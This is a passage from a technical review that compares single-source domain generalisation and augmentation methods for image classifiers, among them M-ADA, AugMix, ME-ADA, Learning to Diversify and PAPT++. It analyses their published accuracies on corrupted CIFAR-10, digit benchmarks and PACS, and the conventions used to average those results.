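If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the two gradients have an inner product of 0.6, the trial step lowers the loss on the generated images by about 0.06. If the inner product is −0.6, the step raises that loss by about the same amount. The update therefore moves the weights towards values from which a step on clean images also lowers the loss on generated ones. Qiao and colleagues used three generated domains, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2000$, which they chose by classification accuracy.

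The paper's theory replaces the ball around the source with a shell. The worst-case distribution must lie within $\rho$ of the source in features and at least $\eta$ away in pixels (this $\eta$ is a distance, not the step size). The clean source and any corruption that changes the pixels by less than $\eta$ fall outside the shell, so the clean loss in step 5 has to protect performance on them. *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (Peng, Qiao and Zhao, 2021), a journal version of the paper, gives this as the reason for including the clean loss.

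The algorithm differs slightly from the theory, which measures how far $x^+$ has moved from $x$, while the reconstruction error compares $x^+$ only with its own reconstruction. Qiao and colleagues also tried the plain pixel distance $\|x-x^+\|^2$ as the third term. At severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 61.9% with no third term, 62.0% with pixel distance, 63.3% with an ordinary auto-encoder and 65.6% with the Wasserstein version. The term closest to the theory therefore added almost nothing, though it may have needed a different $\beta$. The benefit seems to come from using images that the auto-encoder reconstructs poorly, rather than from distance itself.

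On digits, removing the feature-distance term lowers average accuracy from 59.5% to 58.7%, while removing the relaxation term lowers it to 55.4%. The feature-distance term, which expresses the assumption that unseen shifts lie close to the source, therefore contributed less in this test than the relaxation term, which pushes images away. This does not show that distance is irrelevant, because the limited number of ascent steps also restricts how far the images move. Qiao and colleagues report no corresponding result on CIFAR-10-C.

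### Accuracy at each severity

The classifier for CIFAR-10-C is a Wide ResNet 16-4, a residual network with 16 layers and four times the usual number of channels, trained for 200 passes through the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 19 corruption types. The last column is the share of ERM's errors that M-ADA removes.

| Severity | ERM | 2018 method | M-ADA | Gain over ERM (points) | Errors removed |
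|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 90.5 | 2.7 | 22% |
| 2 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 86.8 | 5.3 | 29% |
| 3 | 75.5 | 77.6 | 82.5 | 7.0 | 29% |
| 4 | 68.2 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 8.2 | 26% |
| 5 | 56.1 | 58.3 | 65.6 | 9.5 | 22% |

Qiao and colleagues report a relative gain of 16.9% at severity 5, which is 9.5 points divided by ERM's accuracy of 56.1%. They conclude that the benefit grows with severity. That holds for accuracy, in points or in relative terms, but M-ADA removes about the same share of errors at severity 1 as at severity 5. The accuracy gain is larger at severity 5 because ERM makes many more errors on strongly corrupted images.

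M-ADA's lead is also much larger than the spread between training runs, which is 1.2 points at severity 5. At that severity, the 2018 method leads ERM by 2.2 points with a spread of 2.5, so its lead could be due to chance.

On average, worst-case training does no worse than ERM on mild corruptions, although the 2018 method's losses on USPS had suggested it might do slightly worse. It is less accurate than ERM on some individual corruption types that barely reduce ERM's accuracy. At severity 5, ERM correctly classifies 91.3% of the brightness images and 89.1% of the saturation images, compared with 90.8% and 87.6% for M-ADA and 89.9% and 82.9% for the 2018 method.

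### Where the gains come from

Averaging the published severity 5 accuracies within each family shows less even results. The table follows Qiao and colleagues in grouping brightness and spatter with the digital corruptions, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich group them with weather.

| Training | Weather (3 types) | Blur (5) | Noise (4) | Digital (7) | All 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.3 | 51.5 | 32.8 | 68.0 | 56.1 |
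| 2018 method | 71.7 | 55.0 | 32.5 | 69.5 | 58.3 |
| M-ADA without relaxation | 74.0 | 49.4 | 54.4 | 70.0 | 61.9 |
| M-ADA without meta-learning | 74.9 | 58.0 | 53.8 | 70.0 | 64.2 |
| M-ADA | 75.5 | 60.5 | 55.9 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

The four noise types account for just over half of M-ADA's total gain. Without them, the average gain falls from 9.5 points to 5.8 over the remaining 15 types. The four also overlap as tests, since they all add random errors to individual pixels and accuracy on them rose together, by between 19.5 and 27.9 points. CIFAR-10-C is therefore less varied than the phrase "19 domains" suggests.

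The relaxation term matters most for blur, where it raises accuracy by 11 points. Without it, M-ADA does worse than ERM on blurred images, though far better on noisy ones. One likely reason is that a search which changes pixels individually produces fine-grained patterns that resemble noise. Blur removes fine detail, so training on these patterns may not help with it and could even hurt. Meta-learning adds 1.4 points overall, and Qiao and colleagues find that it also reduces the variation between runs.

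The 2018 method shows no improvement in the noise column, yet adding either new component alone produces nearly all of the 23-point gain. It would be a coincidence if two such different components each had the same effect, so some other difference between the implementations, such as the size or number of search steps, might explain the gain.

Another reason to be careful with this baseline is that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2021) got different results when they retrained the 2018 method on the same type of network for *Learning to Diversify for Single Domain Generalization*. They use only the 15 standard corruptions and average the four family averages, so their totals differ from those above. Scored this way, M-ADA leads the 2018 method by about eight points on the accuracies published in 2020, but by only about three on the re-run. The re-run is better than M-ADA on blur (67.0% against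 63.8%) and digital corruptions (66.6% against 65.1%), and much worse on noise (40.0% against 54.2%). It used a different batch size and learning-rate schedule, which may explain part of the change. M-ADA still has an advantage on noise, but its general advantage over the older method is less certain.

M-ADA fails most clearly on contrast, where it classifies only 29.7% of images correctly at severity 5, compared with 36.9% for ERM. The 2018 method and both reduced versions of M-ADA also do worse than ERM there. M-ADA gains only 3.4 points on fog, which also reduces the differences between pixels. Fog is therefore among the corruptions that M-ADA helps with least, although it best fits the everyday idea of an unfamiliar domain.

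### Dividing by ERM's error

Qiao and colleagues also report an mCE, but they divide by the error of the same network with ordinary training instead of AlexNet's:

$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{E_i^{f}}{E_i^{\mathrm{ERM}}}.$$

ERM therefore scores exactly 1, and a value below 1 is an improvement. Three corruptions at severity 5 show how it works:

| Corruption | ERM error | M-ADA error | Ratio | Gain (points) |
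|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 74.35 | 54.82 | 0.74 | 19.5 |
| Snow | 25.64 | 19.41 | 0.76 | 6.2 |
| Fog | 34.08 | 30.64 | 0.90 | 3.4 |

The mean of the three ratios is 0.80. Impulse noise and snow have nearly the same ratio, although one gained three times as many points as the other, and M-ADA still misclassifies more than half of the impulse-noise images. (The paper's main text lists snow among the corruptions that gained more than 10%. The appendix has frost in its place, which fits the results, since frost gained 15.1 points.)

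M-ADA's mCE over all 19 types is 0.82. The severity-5 accuracies alone reproduce this number, so it doesn't include the lower severities. M-ADA made more errors than ERM on three types, with ratios of 1.05 for brightness, 1.11 for contrast and 1.13 for saturation. Saturation has the highest ratio, although M-ADA lost only 1.5 points on it and 7.2 on contrast, because ERM made so few errors on saturation. The 0.82 can't be meaningfully compared with published ImageNet-C scores, which use a different baseline network and different images.

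The relative mCE (RmCE) also takes ERM as its baseline:

$$\mathrm{RmCE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{E_i^{f}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{f}}{E_i^{\mathrm{ERM}}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{ERM}}}.$$

M-ADA scores 0.77. Readers cannot recompute this figure from the results tables, which omit the clean errors. Subtracting the clean errors gives even more influence to corruptions that hardly affect ERM. For example, if both models had a clean error of 5%, the ratio for brightness would rise from 1.05 to 1.13, although their errors on that corruption differ by only half a percentage point.

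### Digits and road scenes

M-ADA's results on digits are a test of whether success on corruptions goes with success on other domains. The models trained on 10,000 MNIST images, as in 2018 (accuracy in per cent):

| Training | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.8 | 52.7 | 39.7 | 76.9 | 49.3 |
| 2018 method | 35.5 | 60.4 | 45.3 | 77.3 | 54.6 |
| M-ADA | 42.6 | 67.9 | 49.0 | 78.5 | 59.5 |

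M-ADA's average gain over ERM is 10.2 points, close to its 9.5-point gain on severity-5 corruptions. It also beats an ensemble of models trained with the 2018 method, which scores 55.8% and has seven times as many parameters. But target data helps more than either method. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning M-ADA on seven labelled house-number images per class raised its accuracy on SVHN from 36.6% to 56.3%.

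The gains are smaller on SYNTHIA, the simulated road scenes. The models are trained on highway scenes and, as in the 2018 tests, tested on different streets. Averaged over ten test conditions, M-ADA raises mean intersection over union from ERM's 18.7 to 22.3 when the training scenes show dawn, from 27.2 to 29.0 when they show fog, and from 35.0 to 37.5 when they show spring. It beats ERM in 26 of the 30 tests. For a model trained on the highway in spring, the score rises from 26.4 to 31.0 in the New York-like city's fog but stays at about 52 in the European town's fog. For a model trained on the highway in fog, the score in the New York-like city's fog falls from 34.8 to 32.0, even though the weather is the same as in training.

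Seven training methods appear in both the CIFAR-10-C and the digit tables: ERM, the 2018 method, three versions of M-ADA, and two methods called CCSA and d-SNE that pull together the features of images from the same class. Their order by average accuracy is the same on both benchmarks, except that ERM and CCSA, which are almost level, swap places. This is some evidence for treating corruptions as one more kind of domain shift, but four of the seven methods are closely related, so the matching order may reflect what they have in common.

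The agreement weakens with other methods. *Uncertainty-guided Model Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Qiao and Peng, 2021) reports results for mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, mixup raises a Wide ResNet's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%, above the 2018 method's 75.3%. On digits it reaches only 50.1%, less than a point above ERM and well below the 2018 method's 54.6%. Wang, Luo and colleagues report a similar mismatch for ME-ADA, a worst-case method that also looks for images on which the model's predictions are uncertain. ME-ADA beats M-ADA on corruptions (70.8% against 64.7%) but is no better on digits (59.3% against 59.5%). Corruption scores are therefore not a reliable way to choose between these methods for digits.

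### The 2021 extension

Qiao and Peng drop the auto-encoder and the search over pixels. A small auxiliary network instead learns the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of Gaussian noise, which the method adds to the features $h$ inside the classifier:

$$h^+=h+\mathrm{Softplus}(e),\qquad e\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma).$$

The softplus function keeps the added values positive. The auxiliary network learns to raise the classification loss without moving the final features too far, so the noise is still adversarial. The method then blends $h$ with $h^+$ in a random proportion and softens the label to match by giving the other classes a small share of the probability. For CIFAR-10, Qiao and Peng add the noise only after the first layer, because adding it in later layers severely reduced accuracy.

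The new version raises average accuracy on digits from M-ADA's 59.5% to 61.3%. Nearly all of the gain comes from SYN, the computer-generated digits, where accuracy rises from 49.0% to 57.1%, while accuracy on MNIST-M and USPS falls slightly. Peng and colleagues report that the new version needs about 25% fewer parameters and 30% less training time, and raises the SYNTHIA averages by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Their journal paper reprints the 2020 results on CIFAR-10-C without adding results for the new version.

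Qiao and Peng do test the new method on corruptions, but with different networks and only 15 corruption types, so the figures aren't comparable with those from 2020. On a Wide ResNet 40-2, accuracy is 73.1% for ERM, 80.2% for M-ADA and 83.4% for the new method. As before, the largest gains are on noise, and there are small losses on brightness and contrast. Replacing the learned noise with ordinary random noise lowers accuracy from 70.2% to 64.0% on severity-5 corruptions, and from 61.3% to 51.0% on digits, where it is barely better than ERM.

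They also tested the methods on speech that had been artificially corrupted, for example with background noise, a different pitch or stretched timing. M-ADA scored 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than ERM, with the largest gain on background noise, and the new method scored 1.5 to 2.1 points higher than ERM. Evidently, these methods don't always bring large gains when the corruption is artificial.

M-ADA soon became a standard baseline. *Domain Generalization via Inference-time Label-Preserving Target Projections* (2021) uses the same 19 corruption types and reports 68.2% at severity 5, against M-ADA's 65.6%. Wang, Luo and colleagues reach 72.6% on the 15 standard types with a method that generates new image styles, and raise the digit average to 74.5%. More recent papers have kept the digit comparison. *PEER pressure* (2025) copies M-ADA's digit results from the original paper, and *Bi-Level Optimization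 for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) still lists M-ADA's 59.5%. The 2026 paper uses digits, PACS and DomainNet (another collection of images in several styles) as its benchmarks, and does not include a corruption benchmark.

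## Domain methods and image augmentation compared on the same corrupted images

Qiao and colleagues compared M-ADA only with ERM and other domain methods. A second group of researchers was already working on the same corrupted images but called the problem robustness to data shift. They trained on copies of the clean images altered by simple operations such as rotation, instead of generating new domains. If thinking in terms of domains leads to better methods for corruptions, those methods should score higher than the simple operations under equal conditions.

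### AugMix: random chains of simple operations

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, start from two known difficulties. Networks trained on a particular distortion tend to memorise it and fail on others, so the training images need variety. But applying many operations in a row soon produces images that look like nothing in the data. AugMix gets its variety from several short sequences instead:

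1. Build three chains, each of one to three operations drawn at random, with random strengths. A chain might rotate the image by two degrees and then shift it sideways.
2. Apply each chain separately to the original image $x$, and average the three results pixel by pixel. The weights $w_i$ are random and add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original in a random proportion $m$.

The result is

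$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x).$$

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution and $m$ from a Beta distribution, and the default settings make all proportions equally likely. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 and the three chains turn it into 100, 160 and 40. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 106. If $m$ is 0.6, the final value is $0.6\cdot100+0.4\cdot106=102.4$. Two of the chains changed the pixel's brightness by 60, but in the training image it changes by only 2.4.

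AugMix makes two such mixtures of each training image and compares the class probabilities that the network assigns to the original ($p_0$) and to the mixtures ($p_1$ and $p_2$). The training loss is

$$\mathcal L(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2),\qquad \mathrm{JS}=\frac13\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M),$$

where $M$ is the average of the three predictions and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the three predictions agree. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.8 on one mixture and 0.4 on the other, with "dog" taking the rest, $M$ gives it 0.7 and JS is about 0.11. JS can't exceed $\ln 3$, about 1.10, for three distributions, so one badly distorted mixture cannot dominate the loss. The true label enters only through the original image, and the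 mixtures affect training only through the demand for agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues report that a single mixture worked less well and that a third added little.

They took the operations from AutoAugment, which searches for the augmentations that most improve accuracy on a task, and removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a patch of the image). They also used no noise or blur, so that none of the training operations would be among the 15 test corruptions. Some of the remaining operations may still have effects similar to those of a corruption.

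AugMix reduces the error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%, averaged over four networks, 15 corruption types and all five severities. On ResNeXt, the best of the four networks, the error falls from 27.5% to 10.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues find an improvement for every corruption at every severity. AutoAugment, without the operations that AugMix also excludes, reduces the average error only to 26.0%. The choice of operations therefore explains little of AugMix's gain, most of which probably comes from the mixing and the consistency loss.

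### The entropy term in ME-ADA

On the domain side, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, extend the 2018 method of Volpi and colleagues. Their method, ME-ADA, searches for an altered image $x^+$ that maximises

$$\mathcal L(\theta;x^+,y)+\beta\,h(\theta;x^+)-\gamma\,\|z-z^+\|_2^2,\qquad h=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i .$$

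The first and last terms are the classification loss and the penalty for moving the features, as before. The new term $h$ is the entropy of the network's prediction, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes.

Suppose there are five classes and the network gives the correct one, "cat", a probability of 0.2. The classification loss is $-\ln 0.2=1.61$ however the other 0.8 is divided among the other classes. If all of it goes to "dog", the entropy is 0.50. If the other four classes share it equally, the entropy is 1.61. The 2018 search gives these two images the same score, apart from the penalty for movement, while ME-ADA gives the second a higher score. ME-ADA therefore searches for images whose predicted probabilities are spread across the classes, as well as images that the network misclassifies.

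Zhao and colleagues derive the term from the information bottleneck, the principle that a good representation discards whatever in the image does not help to predict the label. The search does the opposite and looks for images that the current network cannot compress well. The amount of information that the features $Z$ keep about the image $X$ is hard to compute, so they use a lower bound:

$$I(X;Z)\ge I(X;\hat Y)=H(\hat Y)-H(\hat Y\mid X).$$

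The derivation treats the predicted label $\hat Y$ as a fixed function of the image, which makes the last term, $H(\hat Y\mid X)$, zero. It then estimates $H(\hat Y)$ by the average entropy of the network's output probabilities. But if those probabilities describe $\hat Y$, their average entropy is $H(\hat Y\mid X)$, which was set to zero. A network that gave every image equal probabilities for all classes would have the highest possible average entropy, yet its predictions would carry no information about the image. The simpler motive for the entropy term, finding images that confuse the network, doesn't depend on this derivation, and the case for the term rests on the experiments.

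### AugMix and ME-ADA on the same four networks

Zhao and colleagues tested ME-ADA on the four network types that Hendrycks and colleagues had used, with the same 15 corruptions and all five severities. Their table also has the same baselines. All 48 baseline accuracies for CIFAR-10-C and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100-C, equal 100 minus the errors in the AugMix paper. The only column they left out is AugMix itself. Putting it back gives this comparison for CIFAR-10-C (accuracy in per cent):

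| Network | ERM | Mixup | 2018 method | ME-ADA | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 69.2 | 75.4 | 73.0 | 78.2 | 85.0 |
| DenseNet | 69.3 | 75.4 | 69.8 | 76.9 | 87.3 |
| Wide ResNet 40-2 | 73.1 | 77.7 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 88.8 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 72.5 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 83.4 | 89.1 |
| Mean | 71.0 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 80.5 | 87.5 |

ME-ADA's entropy term clearly improves on the 2018 method, which does slightly worse than mixup on average. AugMix outperforms ME-ADA on every network, by 5.5 to 10.4 points. AugMix removes 57% of ERM's errors, and ME-ADA removes 33%. On CIFAR-100-C, average accuracy is 44.4% for ERM, 52.3% for ME-ADA and 61.7% for AugMix.

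Zhao and colleagues explain in an appendix that they left out AugMix because it depends on a set of pre-defined image corruptions and so has a different research target. The distinction has some merit, since ME-ADA needs no list of label-preserving operations. But their table includes AutoAugment, which also works from a pre-defined list, the one from which AugMix takes its operations. They also report no combination of ME-ADA and AugMix, though nothing obvious prevents a search for hard images from starting at an AugMix mixture.

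This is the closest to a like-for-like comparison of the two approaches. The training schedules mostly match, including the number of passes through the data. One exception is the smaller weight decay Zhao and colleagues used for DenseNet, the network with the largest gap. The methods also differ in computation. AugMix runs the network on three versions of each image at every step, while ME-ADA uses gradient ascent to make its images and then trains on an enlarged set.

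Results from separate papers can also differ for undocumented reasons. For the 2018 method on a Wide ResNet 40-2, Qiao and Peng report 75.3% and Zhao and colleagues report 79.7%, although both list 73.1% for ERM. AugMix's smallest lead over ME-ADA is only about a point larger than this 4.4-point gap. Still, AugMix leads in all eight comparisons across the two datasets, and implementation differences would have to be large and consistent to explain that.

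The two methods also help with different corruptions. ME-ADA raises a Wide ResNet's accuracy by about 25% on glass blur and the three noise types but lowers it slightly on fog, brightness and contrast. M-ADA shows a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues note that the gains are mainly on corruptions that affect fine detail (high spatial frequencies), whereas fog and contrast change the image as a whole.

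### Learning to Diversify: new styles from random filters

*Learning to Diversify*, the 2021 method of Wang, Luo and colleagues, gives up the search over individual pixels. Their objection to it is the one that Qiao and colleagues raised in 2020, that the altered images stay too close to the originals. Their style-complement module passes an image through several parallel branches. Each branch applies a convolution, which works like an image filter, and then changes the mean and spread of the result:

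$$T_k(f)=\sigma_k\,\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu_k .$$

Here $f$ is the filtered image, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and spread, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are learned replacements. A second convolution turns the result back into an image of the original size, and the module blends the outputs of all the branches with random weights. It draws new random filters at every iteration, so $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the only learned parts of a branch.

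The module and the classifier pursue opposing goals based on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The module tries to make the features $z^+$ of a generated image reveal little about the features $z$ of its source. An auxiliary network $q$ learns to predict $z^+$ from $z$, and the module minimises

$$\hat I=\mathbb E_{\text{true pairs}}\big[\log q(z^+\mid z)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{random pairs}}\big[\log q(z^+\mid z)\big].$$

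If the average log-probability is −2 for true pairs and −5 for random ones, $\hat I$ is 3. When $\hat I$ is zero, $q$ predicts a generated image no better from its own source than from any other image. Pushing $\hat I$ that low would also destroy the object in the image, so a further penalty keeps the generated images of each class close to the real ones in feature space. The classifier is trained to increase the mutual information between images of the same class, with a contrastive loss that pulls their features together whether the images are real or generated.

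On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, Wang, Luo and colleagues compare the method with their own re-run of ME-ADA on a Wide ResNet 16-4 (accuracy in per cent):

| Training | Weather | Blur | Noise | Digital | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.3 | 56.7 | 30.0 | 62.3 | 54.1 |
| ME-ADA (re-run) | 74.4 | 71.4 | 66.5 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Learning to Diversify | 76.0 | 69.2 | 73.3 | 72.0 | 72.6 |

The paper reports a gain of approximately 2.6% over the best baseline, ME-ADA. This is a relative gain, since the difference in the table is 1.84 points, or 2.6% of ME-ADA's 70.77. Nearly all of the gain comes from noise. On the other three corruption families, the two methods are nearly equal, at 72.4% and 72.2%, and ME-ADA is better on blur.

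The experiments on PACS show which parts of the method matter, at least for changes of style. A pretrained AlexNet fine-tuned on photographs averages 55.2% on paintings, cartoons and sketches with the full method, and 45.4% without the style-complement module. Removing only the objective that makes generated images less informative about their sources lowers the average by 1.6 points, while removing the objective that pulls images of the same class together lowers it by 4.1. So most of the benefit remains when the module is no longer trained to move away from the source domain. The method then consists of a random blend of filtered copies of an image and a loss that rewards agreement between the copies. AugMix has much the same ingredients, although the AugMix paper describes them without mentioning domains.

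### Why the published averages do not line up

Each of these papers reports an average accuracy or error on CIFAR-10-C, but the averages cover different things.

| Method | Networks | Severities | Corruption types | Averaging | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix (2019) | four, including Wide ResNet 40-2 | 1–5 | 15 | equal weight for each type and severity | ERM, other augmentations, adversarial training |
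| M-ADA (2020) | Wide ResNet 16-4 | each separately, details at 5 | 19 | equal weight for each type | ERM, domain methods |
| ME-ADA (2020) | the same four as AugMix | 1–5 | 15 | equal weight for each type and severity | AugMix's baselines, 2018 method |
| Learning to Diversify (2021) | Wide ResNet 16-4 | 5 in the main table | 15 | mean of four family means | ERM, domain methods |
| PAPT++ (2026) | ResNet-18 | 1–5 | "multiple" | equal weight for each severity | ERM, mixup, domain and flat-minima methods |

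The choice of severities has by far the largest effect. The Wide ResNet 16-4 that Qiao and colleagues trained with ERM scores 87.8% at severity 1, 56.1% at severity 5 and 73.8% on average over all five severities. A table that reports the average will therefore show a much higher accuracy for the same network than one that reports only severity 5.

The other conventions matter less, but they can change a close result. This network's 56.1% at severity 5 is an average over 19 corruption types. Leaving out the four extra types lowers it to about 55.4%. Averaging the four family means instead of the remaining 15 types lowers it to 54.1%, because the three noise types then count for a quarter of the score instead of a fifth. Weighting all 15 types equally would reduce Learning to Diversify's lead over ME-ADA from 1.8 points to 1.5.

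Ignoring these differences can reverse a ranking. PAPT++ has a published average of 82.3%, about ten points above the 72.6% published for Learning to Diversify five years earlier. At severity 5, PAPT++ scores 69.5%, about three points below the older method. Even that comparison involves different networks and perhaps different corruption types, so it doesn't establish which method is better.

These papers don't report scores for AugMix and Learning to Diversify under a common convention, but both can be compared with ME-ADA. AugMix makes a third fewer errors than ME-ADA over all severities on a Wide ResNet 40-2, while Learning to Diversify makes 6% fewer at severity 5 on a smaller Wide ResNet. This suggests that AugMix is stronger on corruptions, but someone would have to run both to be sure.

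### PAPT++ and the test in 2025 and 2026

PAPT++, by Xu and colleagues, is a recent example of worst-case training on this benchmark. It replaces the ball around the source with a set of images that a text-to-image generator can produce for each class. The method first generates 32 reference images per class. In each of eight rounds, it then adjusts a small number of added weights in the generator so that its images raise the classifier's loss, while a penalty keeps the generator close to the references. Each round adds 16 difficult images per class, or 160 for CIFAR-10, to the 50,000 real training images.

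The classifier is a ResNet-18, but its training depends on much larger networks. The framework includes Stable Diffusion v1.5 and its text encoder, HPSv2 (a model trained on human preferences between generated images) and DINOv2 (a general-purpose image model). None of the 2019–2021 methods used comparable networks on CIFAR-10.

Xu and colleagues prove that the target error is at most the worst-case loss over the generator's set plus the maximum loss multiplied by the total variation distance from the target to that set. This bound has the same weakness as the total variation bound for two-class problems and is useful only for corruptions that the generator can already imitate.

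The table below gives accuracies on CIFAR-10-C in per cent. It includes the best variant of UDIM, a 2024 method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly alter the loss.

| Severity | ERM | UDIM | PAPT++ | Gain of PAPT++ over ERM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9 | 81.4 | 90.4 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 72.9 | 78.9 | 87.7 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 70.0 | 76.3 | 84.7 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 79.5 | 13.6 |
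| 5 | 59.9 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 9.6 |
| Average | 68.9 | 75.3 | 82.3 | 13.4 |

PAPT++ removes 60% of ERM's errors at severity 1 but only 24% at severity 5. A method that mainly taught the network to cope with corruption should help most where the corruption is strong, as M-ADA did when measured in percentage points. The largest gains from PAPT++ are on nearly clean images, so much of the improvement may be better classification in general. The baseline could improve considerably in this way, since at severity 1 this ResNet-18 is twelve points less accurate than Qiao and colleagues' Wide ResNet with ERM, although it is about four points more accurate at severity 5. PAPT++ also trains the classifier for 20 passes through the data in every round. Ordinary training with the same schedule and total length would help separate the effect of the generated images from that of the training recipe.

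The result at severity 5 is also uncertain, because PAPT++ leads UDIM by about two points and its standard deviation over three runs is 2.9. The earlier version of the method, PAPT (2025), aimed for diverse images without using the classifier. It was better than UDIM at severity 1 but more than four points worse at severity 5.

Many of the other baselines score close to ERM's 68.9%. DANN, CORAL, GroupDRO and several more methods developed for multiple source domains average between 68.6% and 69.5%, which is unsurprising, since a single source gives them little or nothing to compare. Mixup gains only 0.3 points here, compared with 5.5 on the four networks in the AugMix paper. The benefit of an augmentation evidently depends heavily on the rest of the training recipe, which is a reason not to compare PAPT++'s 82.3% directly with AugMix's 87.5%. AugMix is also missing from this table, although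 Xu and colleagues include it in their tables for two other benchmarks.

Other recent work on single-source domain generalisation no longer tests on corrupted images. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same worst-case training but evaluates its method only on PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet.

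### Does AugMix address out-of-domain generalisation?

*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* groups AugMix, mixup and AutoAugment as methods that improve robustness and accuracy within the source domain but "do not explicitly address out-of-domain generalization". It groups the worst-case methods, including ME-ADA, separately as methods aimed at that goal.

This is hard to defend as a description of AugMix's purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues present AugMix as a remedy for mismatched training and test distributions. The 2026 paper defines a target as any distribution different from the source, and corrupted CIFAR-10 images meet that definition. AugMix outscores ME-ADA on those images.

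The claim has more support if "out-of-domain" means a change in style or image collection. Xu and colleagues list these accuracies for a ResNet-18 trained on one domain and tested on the others. VLCS combines four collections of photographs. A dash marks a missing result.

| Training | PACS, all sources | PACS, trained on photographs | VLCS, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.3 | 33.7 | 59.6 |
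| AugMix | 56.9 | 38.3 | 59.5 |
| Learning to Diversify | 65.2 | 52.3 | – |
| PAPT++ | 73.4 | 61.1 | 74.2 |

AugMix scores 7.5 points higher than ERM on PACS but no higher on VLCS, and Learning to Diversify scores well above AugMix on PACS. AugMix's gain on PACS is doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues report 57.8% for ERM with the same type of network, slightly more than AugMix scores here. They report 65.3% for Learning to Diversify, almost the same as the figure above, so its advantage over AugMix looks more secure.

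The gain from ME-ADA's entropy term also does not extend from corruptions to styles. The term adds about five points to the 2018 method on CIFAR-10-C. On PACS with a single source, Zhang and colleagues find that ME-ADA averages 60.2%, compared with 61.1% for the 2018 method, and Wang, Luo and colleagues find that both score about 51% when trained on photographs alone. So the domain framing does seem to have produced better methods for changes of style but, on the available evidence, not for corruptions.

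*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* offers an explanation that fits these results. In what it calls the "lottery dilemma", a model does well on targets that happen to resemble its augmented training data and poorly on the rest. Its solution still begins with augmentation. It groups ordinary operations, such as Gaussian blur, colour changes and histogram equalisation, into fixed sequences and applies each sequence to the whole training set to create a "surrogate domain", whereas AugMix draws a new combination of operations for every image. A second network then learns to summarise each surrogate domain from a batch of its images and adjust the classifier's features accordingly, which would not be possible if every image in the batch had undergone different operations.

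## Whether the test corruptions are unseen: augmentation overlap and web-scale training data

If a model does well mainly on targets that resemble its augmented training data, a corruption benchmark tests generalisation only when its corruptions differ from what the model trained on. To avoid overlap, Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix every operation that shares a name with a test corruption, but operations with different names can have nearly the same effect on an image.

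Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) demonstrate this with motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, using one kind of simple operation for each network and overlaying altered copies of each image as AugMix does. None of the networks was trained on motion blur, but those trained with geometric operations, such as sideways shifts, still did far better than the baseline on motion-blurred images, while those trained with colour operations did no better than it. Overlaying several shifted copies of a picture smears it along the direction of the shift, much as a moving camera does.

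### Measuring the distance from an augmentation to a corruption

To study this overlap in general, Mintun and colleagues needed a measure of how alike two image transformations are. They take a network that trained with only the default augmentation and read off the features $\hat f(x)$ in its last hidden layer. A transformation $t$ is then summarised by the average change that it causes in these features:

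$$f(t)=\mathbb E_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Two transformations count as similar if they move the features by about the same amount in the same direction, even if their code has nothing in common.

An augmentation scheme produces many different transformations, and one could compare their average with the average of the corruption. This turns out to predict errors badly. In a small experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the test error stayed low until the share was almost zero. Their explanation is that networks are good at memorising rare examples. They therefore use the distance from the corruption to the *nearest* of a large sample $A$ of augmentations, which they call the minimal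 sample distance:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb E_c[f(c)]\big\| .$$

A corruption can be far from the training distribution as a whole and still be close to some of the images the network was trained on. For example, if images are described by a single feature, the corruption might sit at 10, with 999 of every 1,000 augmentations at 0 and the remaining one at 9.5. The averages are then almost 10 apart, but the minimal sample distance is 0.5. The Wasserstein distance that Volpi and colleagues used in 2018 would also be large, because nearly all of the probability has to move.

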